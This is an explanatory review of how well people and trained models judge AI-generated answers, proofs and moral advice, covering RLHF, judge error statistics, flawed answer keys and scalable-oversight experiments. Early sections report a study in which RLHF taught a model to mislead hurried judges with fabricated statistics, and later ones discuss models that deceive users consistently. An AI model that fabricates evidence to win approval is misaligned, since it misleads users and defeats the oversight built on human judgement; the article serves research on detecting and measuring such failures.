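# How reliably people and trained models judge AI-generated arguments, proofs and moral reasoning

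## What it means to judge an AI's answer, proof or moral advice

People judge an AI system's output when they decide whether to believe an answer, accept a proof or follow advice. In research on the subject, a *judge* is the person or trained model that makes this decision. Researchers measure how often judges are right because their verdicts now have important uses, including training new models.

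Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set judges a task of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The judge gets a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a question about the passage, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. The judge has three minutes, though reading the whole passage at an ordinary pace would take about fifteen.

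One question was what would follow from redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which anyone can read free of charge. The right answer was that the publications could improve overall. The model's answer was that publishers would end up with more money. Most of its supporting argument consisted of what looked like quotations, with named researchers, dates and sums, including claims that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. The judge agreed with the model, explaining that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Even genuine figures would not have supported the model's answer, since they concern national economies and the question was about publishers' funds. A reader with enough time can see that, but it is harder to notice under a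 time limit with most of the passage unread.

### What could settle the verdict

Anyone who reads the whole passage carefully can find out which answer to the open-access question it supports. The makers of the question set fixed the correct answers by asking three to five people who had no time limit. Researchers call such a set of accepted verdicts an *answer key*. For other arguments, the key may be a reference book, a measurement or a set of tests for a computer program. "Reliable" then means that the judge's verdicts match the key, and researchers count approvals of wrong answers separately from rejections of right ones. The key may also be wrong, since here it too consists of human verdicts, though from people who had longer to think.

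A mathematical proof either establishes its theorem or does not, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. A reliable judge accepts valid proofs, rejects invalid ones and, ideally, can identify the step that fails. Knowing the correct result does not help much, because a flawed derivation can reach the right number, and a proof of a well-known theorem can still be invalid.

Computers now do this part of the judging for a growing number of theorems. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that someone, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular language for writing such proofs. Formalizing proofs used to be very slow. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years.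 In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was 17 million lines long, which nobody could have read in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

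People still had a job to do there. Experts had vetted the formal *statement* of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that this was the statement Alpöge's code proved. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows why that matters. He writes down, in two lines of Lean, what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and any *n* of at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero refutes it at once. No proof of that version would pass. A statement that is too weak is more treacherous, since a perfectly valid proof of it can sit beside a paper that promises more. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts about 38 among those with Lean code whose code does not even state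 the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.)

Suppose someone asks a model for moral advice, such as whether to report a friend's small tax fraud. No passage or proof checker can show whether the advice is right. A judge can still be reliable in weaker senses: by giving the same verdict a month later, by agreeing with other thoughtful judges, or by ignoring things that should make no difference. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses an example of the last sense. Two economists answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly varying whether the name sounded White or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name should not decide it, so a verdict that changes with the name shows that the judge has made a mistake.

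Judges can agree for years because they share a prejudice, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Irving and Askell suggest a stronger standard, which is the answer a person would give without biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. They connect this with what philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. The standard gives "right" a meaning, but nobody can look up the answer, and Irving and Askell are themselves unsure how well defined the idea is for real people.

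In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that existing tests may poorly measure the moral reasoning models need in real use. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, its philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities argue in *Nature* that plausible-sounding advice is not enough to show moral competence. They say evaluators need to know how and why a model responds as it does before anyone relies on it for decisions such as allocating organ transplants. On this view, judging moral reasoning requires assessing how the model reached its conclusion, not only whether the judge agrees with it.

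### Checking and producing

Judging an answer often takes far less skill than producing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) gives several examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models from human verdicts, says one of the main reasons the method works is that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

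Preparation can widen the gap between how hard an answer is to produce and how hard it is to check. A contest problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a good set of tests saves a programmer from reading someone else's code line by line. But someone has to write the key or the tests, and they only help with questions whose answers can be checked against them.

Checking an answer can also take as much work as producing it, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei's best example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but researchers would need years to test.

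Long proofs are hard to judge for a different reason. A judge can reject a proof because of one bad step, which is usually quick to confirm once somebody points it out, but must be satisfied with every step to approve it. If a 200-step proof has a single gap, a referee who has time to check only 50 steps, picked at random, has a one-in-four chance of finding it. A referee who checks all 200 but wrongly objects to one sound step in every hundred will raise at least one false objection to about 87% of flawless proofs of this length (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). These numbers are only illustrative, because real referees don't pick steps at random and they go back over their objections. Still, greater length makes both missed gaps and false objections more likely. A flaw can also be as small as a sign error, which has already forced the retraction of three of OpenAI's 722 papers, none of which came with Lean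 code.

A judge who doesn't know the field may read a mistake without noticing it. Irving and Askell mention the question of whether an injury counts as medical malpractice, which takes detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. A judge without that knowledge has to rely on surface features such as tone, fluency and the presence of citations. These features are somewhat useful when careless authors also write carelessly, but they are less useful for judging language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right.

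### Where the verdicts go

Users often judge AI answers, mostly without noticing. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and believes the reply, has judged it correct. A mistake can be serious for that person, but it usually affects no one else.

Evaluators collect verdicts to score models. On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie, and the site ranks the models from these votes. Collecting more votes averages out random mistakes, but if voters share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, it makes the ranking more precise without correcting the bias.

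Developers also use verdicts to train models, chiefly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Paul Christiano and colleagues set out the basic loop in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A system acts, people compare pairs of short segments of its behaviour, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to maximise the predicted reward. For language models Lambert divides the process into three steps:

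1. Developers train a model that can follow instructions.
2. People compare the model's answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which takes in a request and an answer and puts out a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

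The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that leads by 1 point has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 3 points has about a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. Some early projects let people mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred an answer, but training used only which of the two they preferred.

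The formula contains no term for truth. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that sometimes both are wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish three things: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and whether a reward model predicts that approval. Developers of a question-answering model want correctness, but they train on predicted approval because asking unhurried experts about every output would cost too much.

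Judges' errors do the most damage in training, where they can be amplified. Suppose that judges tend to approve answers that quote statistics, whether or not the statistics can be traced to a source. A user encounters such an answer only now and then. In RLHF, however, the reward model learns the tendency and scores those answers higher. The language model then produces more of them, and the next round of judges sees more of the answers they judge badly. Random errors do much less harm because they largely cancel out when the reward model is fitted to thousands of comparisons. Errors matter most when they consistently favor something a model can learn to produce. This can happen without anyone intending it. Irving and Askell point out that a system trained on human verdicts may have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

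Developers avoid the problem where they can. In mathematics and programming, they now often reward a model for passing an automatic check, a technique called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Moral advice doesn't meet his first condition for easy verification, that everyone agrees what a good solution is. Human preferences therefore still play their largest role in the parts of training that have no such check, which is also where bias in the judgments is hardest to notice.

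### Who does the judging

Many verdicts come from non-experts, either ordinary users or people whom developers pay to compare answers. Expertise depends on the question, so a number theorist is a layperson on malpractice. Experts can catch errors that others cannot see, but they are scarce and expensive. Irving and Askell add that knowing a field and being good at weighing arguments are different abilities, and a person may have one without the other.

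*Model judges* are trained models that grade or compare the outputs of other models. Some are reward models, and others are general-purpose language models instructed to grade an answer or choose between two, often using a *rubric*, a written list of what to look for and how many points to give. Developers use model judges largely because they cost less than human ones. Lambert estimates that good human data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, and reports that many new projects use verdicts from models instead. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and model verdicts used to train the latest systems. Model judges still depend partly on human judgment, since a reward model learns from human choices and can learn the mistakes in them.

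### The call to study judges by experiment

Irving, then at OpenAI, and Askell argued early on that how people judge AI output should be studied by experiment. Their 2019 essay quotes the writer Brian Christian's remark that practical writing on the Turing test is nearly all about how to make good bots, with very little on how to be a good judge. They thought AI safety had the same gap. If developers train systems on human answers, human bias, ignorance and limited capacity become engineering problems, and machine-learning researchers are not the people best trained to study them.

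It is hard to measure how well people judge the questions where human judgement is most needed, because those questions have no other source of truth to check the judge against. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. They most wanted to test *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. Language models in 2019 were too weak for that, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters as well. The experiments needed plausible false answers, debaters who knew more than the judge, and a few facts the judge could check.

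Their own informal trials showed how much the outcome depends on the set-up. In a debate on a question from theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the debater who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who had little chance to find out what the judge was thinking, never corrected the misunderstanding. For the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

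The essay leaves open how good people are at judging without training, whether anyone can pick out the good judges or teach the others, whether groups do better than individuals, and whether skill at judging carries over from one field to another. The last question may be the hardest to answer, because experimenters can only score judges on questions with known answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, had a similar worry that later debate experiments used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, when many of the questions people bring to these systems have none.

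## How a judge's accuracy and bias are measured

When researchers know the right answers, they can measure a judge's *accuracy*, the share of its verdicts that match the answer key. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake that can have very different consequences. The *false approval rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of right outputs that it marks as wrong.

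*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians' verdicts with the answer key on a language model's answers to 222 medical exam questions. The model got 62 right and 160 wrong. The clinicians approved 57 of the right answers and 89 of the wrong ones, so their accuracy was 58%, slightly above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They rejected only 8% of the right answers but approved 56% of the wrong ones. With the same two error rates on a set that was half right and half wrong, their accuracy would have been 68%.

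### Skill and leniency

A judge can lower the false approval rate just by approving less, so that rate alone does not measure skill. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates skill from leniency. In this theory each output leaves the judge with an impression of how sound it is. Right outputs make a better impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the judge approves whatever passes some threshold. Skill is the distance between the two averages. Leniency is how low the judge sets the threshold. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance is

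d′ = z(true approval rate) − z(false approval rate).

A judge's d′ is z(true approval rate) − z(false approval rate), where the two rates are the shares of right and wrong outputs that the judge approves, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A judge who approves 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. With a stricter threshold, the same judge could cut false approvals to 5% but would then reject about 32% of right outputs.

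Two of the models that Recchia and colleagues tested on graduate-level science questions differed mainly in strictness. Half the solutions they judged were flawed. GPT-4o judged 70% of the solutions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67%. Claude approved 4% of the flawed solutions and rejected 62% of the sound ones, while GPT-4o approved 25% of the flawed solutions and rejected 34% of the sound ones. The formula gives a d′ of about 1.4 for Claude and 1.1 for GPT-4o. With roughly 190 solutions of each kind, the difference in d′ could be due to chance, but the difference in strictness is too large for that. Someone who mainly wanted to keep errors out would do better with Claude, despite its lower accuracy.

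### What an approval is worth

A person who relies on an approved answer wants to know how often approved answers are wrong. This depends on both the judge's error rates and the share of wrong answers among all those judged.

Suppose the judge who approves 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones sees 1,000 outputs. If half are right, the judge approves 450 right ones and 100 wrong ones, so 18% of the approved outputs are wrong. If only a tenth are right, the judge approves 90 right ones and 180 wrong ones, so 67% of the approved outputs are wrong. The judge's skill and leniency are the same in both cases, and accuracy falls only from 85% to 81%. A judge who rejected every output in the second case would be 90% accurate. On hard problems, where most attempts fail, most of the outputs a judge approves can therefore be wrong even if the judge did well on a balanced test.

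The same arithmetic can correct a judge's overall count. On the second batch the judge approved 270 outputs in 1,000, and anyone who took the approvals at face value would report that 27% were right. Writing θ for the true share of right outputs,

approval rate = true approval rate × θ + false approval rate × (1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (approval rate − false approval rate) / (true approval rate − false approval rate).

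Here that is (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.10, the correct figure. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way, dating from 1978, to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it, with a confidence interval, for scores from model judges.

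To correct a judge's verdicts for its errors, researchers need a sample with trusted labels on which to estimate how often the judge is right about each kind of case. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the model GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of a paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. If it had called 10% of some group similar, the corrected share would be about 8%. The correction only works if the error rates are the same across the whole set.

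The formula divides by the gap between the judge's approval rates for right and wrong outputs, so the result is unstable when the gap is small. If a judge approves 60% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, an error of one percentage point in the measured approval rate becomes an error of ten points in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability and notes that reusing the judge's rates for a new model requires the judge to behave the same way on that model's outputs. This assumption may not hold. If training has made the new model's wrong answers more persuasive, the judge will approve more of them than the old rates predict.

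Trusted labels are usually scarce, and their number can limit how much an automated judge adds. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. People label a small set of outputs, which gives the judge's error rates, and the judge labels a large set. In one setting, the limit is 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. The paper uses "false positive" to mean a correct output that the judge flags as wrong, whereas Recchia and colleagues use it to mean an incorrect solution judged correct.

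The judge from the earlier example flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, so it would flag 27.5% of the outputs from a model that fails exactly 25% of the time. If the researchers knew the judge's error rates exactly, a model with a true failure rate of about 24% could pass the test. When they have to estimate those rates from 100 human labels, 25 of them for wrong outputs, the formula in *Noisy but Valid* requires a failure rate of about 17% to leave room for error. An ordinary test on the 100 human labels alone would require 17% or 18%, so the 10,000 extra verdicts from this judge add practically nothing. Extra verdicts from better judges do help, and Feng and colleagues derive how good a judge must be for this to happen.

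Methods called *prediction-powered inference* usually give a more precise estimate from the same labels. In the version that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, researchers start with the share of right outputs in the human-labelled sample. They then add λ times the judge's approval rate on the large set minus its approval rate on that sample. They choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a judge whose verdicts carry no information gets a λ near zero and does little harm to the estimate. Feng and colleagues concede that these methods have more statistical power than theirs, but their method explicitly estimates the judge's two error rates, which helps when choosing between judges.

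### How sure the judge is

Judges can also state how confident they are in a verdict. *Calibration* is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. A developer can then use the stated confidence to identify doubtful cases and send them to someone better qualified.

The *Brier score*, a common measure, is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. A judge who is right 70% of the time but always states 90% confidence also scores 0.25 (0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9²). The same judge would score 0.21 by stating 70%. A judge can be perfectly calibrated without any skill, for example by guessing on a balanced set and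 always stating 50% confidence.

### Agreement between judges

Researchers often have two people judge the same outputs and report how often they agree. Some of that agreement is chance. Two judges who each approve 95% of outputs at random will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) without having read anything. *Cohen's kappa* removes the part expected by chance:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e),

where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement that two judges with these approval rates would reach by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the two random approvers.

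For one part of FindTheFlaws, two doctors separately checked 204 sentences from arguments about surgery. They agreed on 82.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.583, which implies that chance would have given about 58%. It is tempting to read such numbers as a measure of how often the doctors were right, and with some assumptions one can get from agreement to error. Suppose each judge is wrong with probability *p*, and that one judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

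a = (1 − p)² + p².

Agreement of 82% then gives an error rate of either 10% or 90%, because two judges who are each wrong 90% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 90% of the time. Ruling out the 90% error rate requires information beyond how often the judges agree.

The assumption that mistakes are unrelated is harder to defend. Judges learn from the same textbooks, and the same fluent paragraph can fool both of them. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors they always make together. The chance that both are wrong is then p² + r·p(1 − p), and the chance that exactly one is wrong, which is when they disagree, comes to

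disagreement = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r).

If the correlation *r* between the two judges' errors is 0.5, the same 82% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 24% for each judge. About 18% of the verdicts on which they agree are then wrong, compared with about 1% if their errors are unrelated. The judges' agreement doesn't show which case applies, yet researchers commonly put such agreed verdicts into an answer key.

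Adding judges helps only if their errors are not too closely related. Recchia and colleagues had three further clinicians judge the 168 surgical sentences on which the first two agreed, and the majority of the three gave the same verdict as the first two on 91% of them. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the agreement, but all five clinicians could have picked up the same mistaken belief in training. Researchers have to rely much more on agreement for questions with no answer key, such as most moral ones.

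### Where answer keys come from

Besides untimed readers and program tests, answer keys can come from experts who grade whole proofs, as in the Open Proof Corpus.

These answer keys mostly record whether an output is right, so they usually can't show whether a judge who rejects a flawed argument does so for a good reason. FindTheFlaws, a set of five datasets, also marks the flaws themselves. The accuracies below measure how often judges correctly tell sound material from flawed.

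| Dataset | Material | Who marked the flaws, and how | Experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mostly mathematics and science | GPT-4 put an error into an expert's solution and recorded the step; the researchers checked and revised it | no figure | 88% |
| Adversarial MedQA | 222 medical exam questions | Clinicians described what was wrong with GPT-4's answers | 58% | 84% |
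| CELS | 452 arguments on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Two or three specialists judged every sentence | law 90%, Lojban 92%, surgery 91% | law 89%, Lojban 84%, surgery 91% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | Specialists edited deceptive solutions and fixed the first wrong step | no figure | 76% |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted a bug, and tests confirmed it | 98% | 97% |

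The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the last column is weak evidence about current ones. The comparison with experts is also rough. For Lojban, the expert judged the sentences of 20 arguments while the models judged far more, and the surgical figure is a majority vote of three clinicians. CELS also excludes every sentence on which only one reviewer saw a problem, about a fifth of the surgical ones. Those were presumably among the hardest to judge, so both columns may overstate how well the judges do.

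Judges found it easier to tell that something was wrong than to identify the error. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed solutions but identified the marked error in only 41%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Even a model that saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side agreed with the specialists about the first error only 74% of the time. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided whether two descriptions of an error matched, and it may have made mistakes. Still, many of GPT-4o's correct rejections seem to have been based on something other than the actual flaw. Experts had similar trouble in a version of the programming task where an argument reached the right conclusion about a program through faulty reasoning. They matched the accepted description of the fault only 26% of the time. Accuracy counts a verdict as correct even if the judge reached it for the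 wrong reason, but such a judge may fail when the next flaw looks different.

### When the key is wrong

When the answer key is wrong, a judge who answers correctly is marked wrong. If a tenth of the key's entries are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%. A judge who is right 95% of the time scores about 86%, if the judge's errors are unrelated to those in the key. A judge who makes the same mistakes as the key can score higher than a perfect judge.

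Experts working in their own specialty make such errors too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less and had a definite answer that was hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several of these wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with the model's answers. By the researchers' account, the wording of the one problem it missed took some liberties.

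Reviewers who look only at disagreements between the model and the answer key will miss any mistake the two share. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely.

The largest dispute over an answer key concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. Phan, Gatti and colleagues offered prize money for questions and kept only those that leading models failed (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each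 question and did not have to check the answer in full. Scale AI, which helped make the exam, then ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. In a hypothetical example, people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models solve 90% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 34%. The effect grows as models improve and solve more of the sound questions.

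Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked every question in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The revisions fixed unclear questions and faulty explanations as well as wrong answers. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong.

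A grader can also fail to recognise a correct answer and mark it wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from six physics tests and attributed apparent failures to the model, the grader or the test itself. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key wrote the same value as √6·P/18. On the three tests drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to the grader or the test, and the other four to the model. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the review.

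That last rise is probably somewhat too large. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed the faulty ones. They left in any faulty questions that the model had passed, perhaps by making the same mistake as the answer key. The model's rise from 61% to 87% on a test of condensed matter theory is harder to attribute to selective removal, because the auditors kept 49 of the 50 questions, after repairing 29.

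### How the set-up changes the result

Even with a sound answer key, a judge's score depends partly on the conditions of the experiment, such as how much time the judge has. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study were in a hurry. Yet the clinicians in FindTheFlaws reported a median of 29 minutes per question, with internet access, and still approved more than half of the wrong answers. Those questions were unusually hard to judge because the researchers had mostly picked ones the model got wrong. Most of the clinicians were also British, but the answer key was American. On 97 of the original 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the key's answer, and the researchers set those questions aside.

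Pay affects what people aim for. A flat fee per verdict rewards speed. A bonus for matching the answer key rewards care, but it also rewards guessing what the person who wrote the key would think. Prizes for questions that models fail give question writers little reason to check whether a question is hard because of a mistake.

Judges also respond to how many wrong outputs they expect. Partway through the medical study, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right. One clinician, who worked through all the questions, agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after it. That clinician's agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, who divided the same questions among themselves, did not change noticeably. The researchers did not assign the warning at random, so the change may reflect differences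 between the earlier and later questions. Still, judges can change how readily they approve an output, and a test in which half the outputs are wrong may make people more suspicious than they would be with a chatbot that is usually right.

Researchers can measure bias for or against AI authorship much as the two economists did with names on résumés. They show the same answers to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one group that an AI wrote them. The difference in approval between the groups is the effect of the label. With an answer key, researchers can also measure this effect separately for right and wrong answers. If the label lowers approval of both about equally, it has mostly made judges stricter, but if it lowers approval of right answers alone, it has made judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Blind rating*, in which judges do not learn who or what produced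 an output, removes the direct effect of the label, although a recognisable writing style can still reveal the source.

The clinicians in FindTheFlaws could also see the model's full answer when they gave their own. A doctor who has just read a plausible diagnosis may look for reasons to accept it. Reading the same wrong diagnosis can also lead two doctors to make the same mistake, which raises their agreement but lowers their accuracy. Researchers can measure this influence by asking each judge for an answer before and after showing the model's, then counting how often the judge changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

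## Non-experts judging answers they cannot check themselves

Unlike the clinicians in FindTheFlaws, who knew medicine, many people who ask a language model a question know far too little about the subject to answer it themselves. They can still ask the model to explain itself, look for contradictions or search the web. Since 2022, several experiments have tested whether these checks let them tell right answers from wrong ones.

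### An encouraging start

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) examines how people could supervise AI systems that are better than them at a task, a problem called *scalable oversight*. It uses a design proposed by Ajeya Cotra called *sandwiching*. Researchers pick a task at which a model beats ordinary people but not experts, let ordinary people work with the model, and use the experts' answers only to score the answers they reach.

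Five people answered high-school to professional-level exam questions from the MMLU set. Five others answered questions from the QuALITY set about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. Every question had four options, and participants could chat with the model however they liked.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
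| Model, best method of asking | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. The figures exclude one person from each group who had outscored the model without help, which makes the benefit look somewhat larger than it would if everyone were included. Participants saw the right answer after each question, but this probably mattered little, since their accuracy rose by less than one percentage point from the first half to the second.

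Participants said it had helped to ask about single facts before the whole question, restart the conversation, and put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question. Their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, and they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Bowman and colleagues also saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, and warned against relying on the method where the stakes are high.

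### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found from the transcripts that participants sent more messages on exam questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If cross-examining the model had produced the gain, one might expect longer conversations to go better. The result doesn't show that the questioning did harm, because people presumably talk longer about harder questions. But it fits a much simpler strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise going with the model.

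A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could account for the whole gain, even if nobody evaluated a single argument. People who know a share *k* of the answers and guess among four options on the rest score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 57% means they know about 43%. Suppose they copy the model on the other 57% of questions and it gets 57% of those right. They then score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what the participants scored. The match is partly luck, because the model may do worse on questions that people find hard, and better ways of asking it would raise its accuracy.

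The strategy only helps while people know things that the model doesn't. Once the model knows everything its user knows, the user catches none of its mistakes, and the two together score the same as the model alone.

On the story questions, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success, and nobody could have known the answers beforehand. Participants asked the model for quotations and then searched the story for them, so they could check at least part of what it told them. This half of the experiment is therefore better evidence that ordinary people can supervise a model when they have a text to check its answers against.

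### Chatting with a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people's own knowledge would help very little. Each of the 192 participants got four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. They first answered alone, giving a probability, then chatted with the model and answered again. They could not look anything up. The instructions included the tips from Bowman's participants and a note that the model was right most of the time but not always. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

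The paper's introduction to this experiment names GPT-4 as the model, but its methods and appendix show that the researchers used GPT-3.5. They selected the questions based on GPT-3.5's answers, and GPT-3.5 held the conversations and wrote the arguments that some participants read. The researchers used GPT-4 only in a later experiment.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% that participants would have scored by always adopting the model's original answer. The model had been wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, one for each participant. Participants got 72 of these right, fewer than the roughly 96 expected from random guessing. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 103 of the model's 576 right answers, so they lost more questions than they gained by departing from its answers. They approved 82% of right answers and roughly 62% of wrong ones, which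 gives a d′ of only about 0.6.

Participants caught a mistake in only some of the 72 successes. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the chat and argued for it. In another 12, the participant misreported the answer, learned nothing useful, already knew the answer or asked someone else. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the right answer together from its replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model whose false beliefs were consistent, or one that was competently deceiving its user.

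Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model before the chat, one for each answer. Reading both might make people consider the side they would otherwise ignore. These participants scored 73% and the others 69%, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more over the course of the task. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Their Brier scores were worse, at 0.376 against 0.329 (apparently on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0.5). This is probably because the arguments made them less sure of a model that was usually right. The same caution might have improved their scores with a model that was wrong half the time.

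### Looking it up

The median chat lasted seven minutes per question, which is little time to learn contract law. For the larger experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants gave an initial probability, a second after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and a final one after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. GPT-4 was again right on three in four questions. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

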